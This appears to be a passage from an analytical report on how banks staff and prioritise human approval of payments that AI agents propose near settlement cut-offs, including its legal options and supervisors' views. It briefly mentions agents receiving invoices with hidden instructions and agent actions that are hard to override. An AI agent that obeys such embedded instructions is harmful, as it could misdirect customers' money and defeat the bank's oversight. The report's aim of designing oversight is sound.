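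A bank whose reviewers are behind is unlikely to get a later cut-off and cannot count on leniency over penalties. After the T2 failure, EU regulators did not expect securities depositories to charge the usual cash penalties for trades that failed to settle on 27 and 28 February, according to A&O Shearman's *ESMA statement on treatment of settlement fails following incident affecting T2S* (2025). They seem very unlikely to make the same exception for one firm that scheduled too few reviewers.

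Banks have built up backlogs of manual checks, as Bank of America did with disputes in 2020 and some firms in the FCA's review did with sanctions alerts. These backlogs did not involve proposals from AI agents, but they also grew because cases arrived faster than people could check them.

### How one bank's delay affects others

A late payment leaves the receiving bank with less money than it expected. If that bank was going to use the money for its own payments, it has to draw on its balance, borrow from the central bank or delay those payments. In Business Day's *Outage hits ECB's multitrillion euro payment system* (2025), Michael Thomas, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, described the same mechanism for securities trades after the T2 failure. He said that when each transaction depends on the one before, one break can hold up the whole series, and that a longer delay ties up more cash that firms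 need for other purposes.

Whether a review backlog could cause missed settlement depends mostly on the size of the payments in it. Forty Fedwire payments of the median size, about $18,000, total $720,000, which is too little to matter to a large bank, but forty of the average size, $5.4 million, total $216 million. If the queue also contains proposed transfers from an agent in the treasury department, one of them could be larger than all the customer payments combined.

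The number of late payments can be a very poor measure of their importance. In August 2025, T2 rejected only about four payments a day, but together they were worth an average of €39.5 billion a day. The ECB attributes this peak to a few very large payments that failed on individual days because of problems or errors at the participating banks. It does not explain what went wrong, so the cause may have had nothing to do with human approval.

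Most banks in the euro area currently have enough money in their accounts to keep making payments if one incoming transfer is an hour late. They fund their payments from incoming money, their own balances and intraday credit, which is an interest-free overdraft from the central bank that they must repay by the end of the day. In 2025, banks used this credit for less than 2% of the value settled in T2, compared with 10.5% in January 2016. If central banks let those balances shrink, the same review backlog would force more banks to hold back payments.

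A queue that holds large payments until late in the day also increases the damage from a system failure. Armantier, Arnold and McAndrews warn in *Changes in the Timing Distribution of Fedwire Funds Transfers* that sending large payments late can worsen the shortage of money caused by an operational breakdown. In the example, 80 payments are still waiting for a reviewer at 5:00 p.m. If the bank's connection to Fedwire fails then, none of them can settle until it recovers, while the payments that reviewers approved at noon have already gone out.

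### What AI agents change

Customers decide how many payments they order, so replacing clerks with an AI agent does not by itself create more payments to review. Suppose the clerks in the example could prepare at most 80 payments an hour. The reviewers then never received more than they could handle, and the surplus from 3:00 to 5:00 p.m. waited to be prepared. With the agent, preparation takes a minute, so the surplus waits for review instead. About 40 payments miss the cut-off in both cases, but review now appears to cause the delay.

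Reviewers' load grows if the bank uses the time saved on preparing payments to take on more work without adding reviewers. For example, it might accept same-day orders later in the afternoon, or have an agent in the treasury department propose transfers that nobody had time to consider before. Each decision may look reasonable to the department that makes it.

Agents can also lengthen the queue by submitting many cases at the same moment. With eight reviewers, 60 cases that arrive at random over an hour wait 1.1 minutes on average. If an agent works through a shared mailbox and submits all 60 together, the reviewers need 48 minutes to finish them and the mean wait is almost 20 minutes. Smaller batches also lengthen waits when the team is busy. At 76 cases an hour, submitting them in groups of five at random times raises the mean wait from 12.7 minutes to a little over 40.

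The worst batches may follow a fault. Suppose the agent stops at 3:00 p.m., restarts at 4:00 and immediately submits the 120 payments that arrived in between. The reviewers have nothing to do for an hour, then receive 240 cases in the next. At 6:00 p.m., 120 payments are still waiting instead of 40. The agent catches up within minutes, so its performance record would show only a one-hour interruption.

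The best measured example of what happens to reviewers comes from software development, so it is only an analogy for banking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 code changes proposed by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. The company's chief technology officer had set the goal of doubling the number of changes per engineer with AI. A colleague would normally read a change before it went into the product, which is similar to a blocking review.

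The number of proposed changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The company kept up by relying more on software review, rather than by having people review faster. The share of changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by software rose from about 19% to about 84%.

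The share of changes that human reviewers commented on also fell, from about 39% to about 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that people checked less, since a reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, although this measure misses many kinds of defect. The company set no limit on spending on AI tools and strongly encouraged their use, so its volume probably rose more than it would at most organisations. The exact size of the effect is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

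Unlike a payment, a code change can wait until tomorrow, and the company was free to let software approve it. If a bank's policy requires a person to approve every payment, software can't approve any of them, and those still in the queue at the cut-off will be late. In the payment example, doubling the load per reviewer would leave 400 of 1,040 payments late, ten times as many as before.

After adjusting for size, AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other changes by the same authors. That time includes waiting as well as reading, so the 20% can't be applied directly to the minutes spent reviewing each payment. If reviews of an agent's payments did take 20% longer than the six minutes in the example, the number of late payments would double from 40 to 80.

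Reviewers who are behind may also shorten their reviews. The eight reviewers could finish all 280 payments that arrive after 3:00 p.m. if they cut each review from six minutes to just over five, perhaps by not comparing the account number with the customer's e-mail. They would then be done by 6:00 p.m. The bank's records would show no late payments and an approval for every case, so a manager would have no reason to add a reviewer.

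## What to do with a case before its time runs out

At 16:20 on Tuesday, the British manufacturer's £400,000 payment is still waiting for a reviewer. Its latest approval time is 16:35. A full review takes six minutes, so it has to start by 16:29. A three-minute check of the payee, account number and amount can start as late as 16:32. By 16:35 the bank has to approve the payment, release it unreviewed or accept that it will probably not go out that day.

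### Five options for an unreviewed case

| Option | When it is lawful | Main cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve after a shorter check | Payments generally | More errors get through | The bank, if its agent made the error |
| Refuse and notify the customer | EU and UK: on a ground in the contract or other law. US wires: before acceptance, unless the bank has agreed to execute | The payment does not go out | Mostly the customer |
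| Use a legal extension | Only if its conditions apply, such as suspected fraud | Interest, charges and waiting | The bank for UK interest and charges, the customer for other losses |
| Move to the next business day by agreement | If the new date meets the statutory deadline, or the customer replaces the order | A day's delay | The customer, unless the bank compensates |
| Release and check afterwards | Payments generally | Recovering money sent in error | The bank, if its agent made the error |

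Payment law does not prescribe how long a reviewer must look at a payment. The bank should decide in advance what a short check includes, because otherwise hurried reviewers will skip different things, such as the account number or the amount. Reviews of disputes and credit refusals can't be shortened as much. Even when time is short, a US bank has to investigate a claim before rejecting it, and a letter refusing credit must give the true reasons.

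Refusing a payment order is mainly an option for US banks. A European or British bank cannot refuse a valid order just because its reviewers are busy, and a British bank can use the fraud extension only if it suspects the particular payment. In the US, a bank can get more time on a disputed transfer by provisionally crediting the customer, even if it suspects nothing.

The manufacturer can agree by telephone to wait until Wednesday, which releases the bank from its same-day promise and still meets the statutory deadline of D+1. The parties cannot extend that deadline by agreement. On Wednesday afternoon, the manufacturer could still cancel the order and place a new one for Thursday, but a bank that routinely asked customers to do this would have trouble defending the practice. American consumers cannot waive their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act by agreement, so the bank can't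 rely on their consent to extend a dispute deadline.

A bank that releases a payment unreviewed should check it within minutes, while the money is more likely to still be in the payee's account. The bank's policy has to allow unreviewed releases beforehand and name who may authorise them. Automated decisions about individuals need more care. Freshfields explains that people in the UK generally have the right to know when a firm makes a decision about them without meaningful human review, and to ask for a human to review it. Approving a credit refusal in ten seconds might not count as meaningful review.

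### When nobody acts

Software that approves every case at its deadline would keep payments on time, but the cases still open then are not a random sample. A reviewer who finds an invoice puzzling may put it aside and take an easier case. A criminal who learned of the rule could also send false invoices at the busiest hour, when the bank is most likely to release them unread.

Letting a customer's payment order expire without telling the customer is no safer. In Europe and Britain, a bank generally has to either execute the payment or notify the customer that it has refused, and here it would have done neither. The customer would believe the money was on its way and have no reason to warn the supplier or pay from another account.

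Letting a proposal expire works in some cases where nobody outside the bank is waiting for it. If a treasury agent proposes moving £50 million and no one approves it in time, the proposal can lapse, as long as the treasury desk gets an alert and can still cover the outflow another way.

The bank therefore needs a separate default for each kind of action:

- Payments to established payees below a set limit go out, and an employee checks them immediately afterwards.
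- Payments to new payees or above the limit stay blocked, and a named manager gets an alert in time to call the customer.
- A disputed US transfer leads to provisional credit by the last permitted day.
- A credit application has no safe default, so the alert has to come several days before the deadline.

### How far the bank can undo each action

| Action | How the bank can correct it | What can prevent a full correction |
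|---|---|---|
| Fedwire or CHAPS payment | Ask the receiving bank to return the money | Settlement is final, and the payee may refuse |
| ACH credit | Send a reversal within five banking days of settlement | The payee may have emptied the account |
| Instant payment | Send a recall or return request | The payee can spend the money within seconds |
| Rejected dispute | Reopen the claim and credit the customer | The customer may already have missed rent |
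| Refused credit | Reconsider and offer the loan | The applicant may have lost the purchase |

ACH rules allow reversals only for certain errors, such as a duplicate payment, a wrong payee or a wrong amount. If a US bank wires money to the wrong payee, it generally can't charge its customer for the payment. It has to recover the money from the payee under the law of mistake and restitution, which can take years if the payee contests the claim.

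The direction of an error also matters, because a bank can correct a wrong refusal more easily than a wrong approval. It can pay a claim it wrongly rejected or reconsider a loan it refused. Taking money back from a customer is harder, and once the bank has lent to the wrong applicant, it depends on that person to repay.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, raised the same concern in its June consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It warned that overriding or remediating agents' actions "can be difficult or impossible". Stephen T quoted this warning in his reply, *Stephen T independent response*, and recommended that firms test in advance whether they can deactivate an agent.

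### Which case to review first

Suppose an agent's proposal has probability *p* of containing an error, the error would cause a loss *L*, and the bank can expect to recover a share *r* of it. Releasing the payment unreviewed then costs, on average,

*E* = *p* × *L* × (1 − *r*)

If a full review catches a share *d* of errors, a review before the deadline reduces this cost to (1 − *d*)*E*. Holding the payment and reviewing it the next day costs the same amount plus the cost of delay, *D*. When no reviewer is free, the bank would choose the cheaper of releasing and holding. The value of a review today is the amount it saves compared with that choice:

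*V* = the smaller of *dE* and *D*

The value of reviewing a case today, *V*, is the loss the review prevents (*dE*) or the delay it prevents (*D*), whichever is less. However, *V* is always *dE* if the law does not allow the bank to hold the payment, and always *D* if the bank may not release it unreviewed. The bank should divide each case's *V* by the minutes its review takes and start with the case that has the highest result.

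*L* and *D* should include customers' losses. A bank that counted only its own liability would treat most delays as costing almost nothing, because it often owes only interest.

For example, at 16:29 on Tuesday one reviewer is free and two payments have a latest approval time of 16:35. One is from the manufacturer to a supplier it has never paid before. The manufacturer has agreed to wait until Wednesday, and a delay would cost £88 in interest and £22 in staff time. The other is a £350,000 payment from a food importer, whose cargo stays in port at £2,000 a day until the British seller has the money. The probabilities are invented, and a full review catches 90% of errors.

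| | Manufacturer | Importer |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | £400,000 | £350,000 |
| Chance of an error | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Share recoverable | 50% | 50% |
| *E*, average loss if released unreviewed | £400 | £175 |
| *dE*, loss a review prevents | £360 | £157.50 |
| *D*, cost of delay | £110 | £2,000 |
| *V*, value of a review today | £110 | £157.50 |

The reviewer should review the importer's payment now and hold the manufacturer's overnight, even though the manufacturer's is riskier. This costs £167.50 on average, of which £110 is for the delay and £57.50 is for errors that the reviews miss. Reviewing the manufacturer's payment instead and releasing the importer's without review would cost £215.

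The reviewer could also spend three minutes on each payment. This would be better than fully reviewing one payment if the short check caught more than about 71% of errors. Comparing account numbers might catch that many if most of the agent's serious errors are in account numbers. The bank can use its record of past corrections to find out whether they are.

The result depends heavily on *p*. If the importer's payment had less than about a 1 in 1,400 chance of an error, the reviewer should take the manufacturer's instead. Few banks will know such small probabilities accurately, especially for an agent they have just introduced.

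### Should every agent action wait for approval?

This uncertainty is a strong reason to block every action. An agent's clean record is weak evidence of what it will do after a model update, or when it reads an invoice containing hidden instructions. The FSB's final October report, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), warns that agents' actions and capabilities can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. One fault could also affect hundreds of payments at once. Five hundred wrong payments of £2,000 add up to £1 million, even though each looks too small to need a reviewer.

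Approval also makes a particular person responsible for checking a payment that the bank may never get back. If no employee looked at the payment, the senior manager responsible for the agent has to explain the loss using system logs and a policy document.

However, blocking every payment until it is reviewed means the same reviewers must check both £60 refunds and £400,000 transfers. When the queue grows, some payments miss their deadlines and reviewers rush the others, including the risky ones. In the earlier example, halving the share of payments sent for review removed the afternoon backlog. Reviewers could spend the time saved on payments to new payees and large payments, where an undetected error costs most.

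There is little direct evidence on how many errors bank reviewers miss when they hurry. Deloitte warns of rubber-stamping and missed anomalies in high-volume work, but this is a consultancy's opinion rather than a measurement. He and colleagues found that code reviewers commented on a smaller share of changes as their load grew, but those reviewers had no payment cut-off to meet, and the fraud analysts that Amarasinghe and colleagues studied had more time than usual.

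### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A payments employee missed the error, as did a second official assigned to check the transaction before it was processed the next morning, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Fortune (2025). A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit posted. Citi reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left the bank, according to Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025).

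Two people missed the mistake although the amount was about 290 billion times too large. This is good evidence that a second approval can fail even on an obvious error. The case is poor evidence about hurry, because press accounts do not mention time pressure and processing was not due until the next business day. The third employee caught the mistake after it was posted, through a check that compared balances, and so did not have to spot it on the same screen as the first two.

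Citi said the transaction was too large to have gone through anyway, according to Entrepreneur's *Citigroup Mistakenly Credited a Customer with $81 Trillion Instead of $280*. If so, the bank's other controls protected it better than its two reviewers did. But a control that stops $81 trillion would not stop $28,000 entered in place of $280, so it can't replace checking the amount against the customer's order.

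Lang (2025) reports in *Bank error in your favor* that Citi had ten near misses of at least $1 billion that year. This figure can't show how often human review fails, because nobody has published how many errors the first or second employee caught.

An earlier error at the same bank was harder to undo. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them almost $900 million. Three people had handled and approved the payment. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and Citibank had to go to an appeals court, which ruled in its favour in September 2022.

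Both cases support keeping a block on large outgoing payments, because recovery is so uncertain, and adding checks that do not depend on the same screen. They give little reason to require approval for small payments to established payees. A bank could release those payments and cap the total the agent can send unreviewed each hour. If a fault affected all 500 of the £2,000 payments, a £50,000 cap would let only 25 of them go out unreviewed in an hour.

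### What supervisors said in 2025 and 2026

Most recent statements from supervisors favour human approval only for higher-risk actions. In the Bank of England speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026) doubted that a person could realistically be involved in everything agents do. She suggested that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed.

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations published in November, makes firms and their senior managers responsible even when a third party supplies the agent. Firms must understand how much autonomy their systems have and which controls they need "in real time and in stress situations", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. A review process that works at noon but fails at 17:00 would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.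 Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the FCA also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by customers' own agents.

UK Finance (2025), the British banks' trade body, complained that expectations about a human in the loop were unclear and could conflict with the purpose of agents. The FCA's Mills Review has since described humans gradually moving from performing individual tasks to setting boundaries and overseeing outcomes (A&O Shearman).

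Many UK firms still leave decisions to people. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports on an October survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support human decisions. The respondents do not represent the whole sector.

The FSB's June draft came closest to a concrete rule for payments, suggesting that firms consider human approval or dual authorisation above certain thresholds and restrict agents' direct access to payment systems (TechInformed). The final guidance is not binding. It calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB also dropped its suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", because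 agents do not reason like humans.

American bank supervisors have said less. Their April 2026 guidance on managing the risks of models excludes agentic AI and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management (Cutover, *Agents Can't Mark Their Own Homework*, 2026). In December 2025, FINRA, which oversees securities brokers rather than banks, flagged agents that act without human validation and approval. It listed human oversight protocols and limits on agents' actions among the possible controls, according to Diagrid's *The 2026 Compliance Checklist for AI Agents in Banking*.

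The EU's financial supervisory authorities have called only for "enhanced governance" of the most advanced models, PYMNTS reports. The AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. These include most systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, but the Act does not require a person to approve each credit decision.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore told parliament in August 2026 that its planned guidelines on AI risk would cover agents and set principles rather than fixed technical rules. Its SAFR framework includes a pause for human approval but does not bind banks. Hong Kong relies on voluntary frameworks.

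### Preparing for the busy hours

None of these supervisors has offered banks more time to review a payment, so a bank has to prepare before payments start waiting for review. Approving limits in advance, which can cover payees, amounts per payment and totals per hour, saves the most time because one decision applies to many payments. The Asian Banker describes a large bank whose fraud-detection system monitors more than 80 million signals a day. Its agent proposes new detection rules, and analysts approve each one before it takes effect. The analysts could never review every signal, but they can review the rules without facing a payment cut-off.

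The queue should put the case whose latest approval time comes soonest first. When there is time for every case, this order avoids most unnecessary delays. When the team is overloaded, however, it can make more payments late. If a reviewer spends six minutes on a payment with five minutes left, that payment will be late and the next one may be too. The software should therefore move a case to a manager when too little time remains for a full review, and the manager can choose among the five options.

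Reserve reviewers can come from other departments if they already have system access and recent practice. In the earlier example of a two-hour peak, two extra people from 3:00 to 5:00 p.m. would be enough on average if someone calls them before the queue forms.

An earlier same-day cut-off for agent-prepared payments helps reviewers only if it moves some orders to the next day. If customers simply place the same orders half an hour earlier, reviewers still have the same amount of work to finish before the evening.

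Stopping new agent submissions is useful for work that can wait, such as treasury proposals without a fixed deadline. The backlog at which to stop is roughly

(reviewers × minutes left ÷ minutes per review) − customer orders still expected

At 3:00 p.m. in the same example, the team can finish 240 cases by the cut-off, but the bank expects 280 orders. The result is below zero, so the agent should submit no optional work for the rest of the day. The bank shouldn't apply this stop to customers' orders, because their deadlines continue to run even if the agent never puts them in the queue.

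### Measuring whether the control works

A monthly average can hide a failure that happens every day at 17:00. The following measures make it easier to find:

- Late cases by cause. The bank should separate slow preparation by the agent, waiting for a reviewer, the review itself and sanctions screening, because more reviewers would help with only some of these.
- Approvals in the last ten minutes before the latest approval time. If reviewers correct 2% of payments at noon but only 0.3% in those ten minutes, they are probably missing errors, unless the late payments are simpler.
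- Review time by hour, including the slowest reviews as well as the median.
- The share of cases that got a full review, a short check or no review, and the share the bank refused or delayed.
- Errors found after release and the money recovered. These figures also improve the estimates of *p* and *r*.
- Delayed payments that turned out to be legitimate. A high share suggests that the bank is delaying payments on weak grounds.
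- Near misses that reviewers or other controls caught. The FCA plans to extend its incident-reporting rules to significant AI failures and near misses.

To measure how many errors reviewers catch, the bank can add test payments with known errors to the queue and use software to block their release. It should run these tests at quiet and busy hours and compare the results. Thirty tests are too few for much confidence, because reviewers who catch all 30 errors could still be missing up to about one in ten overall.
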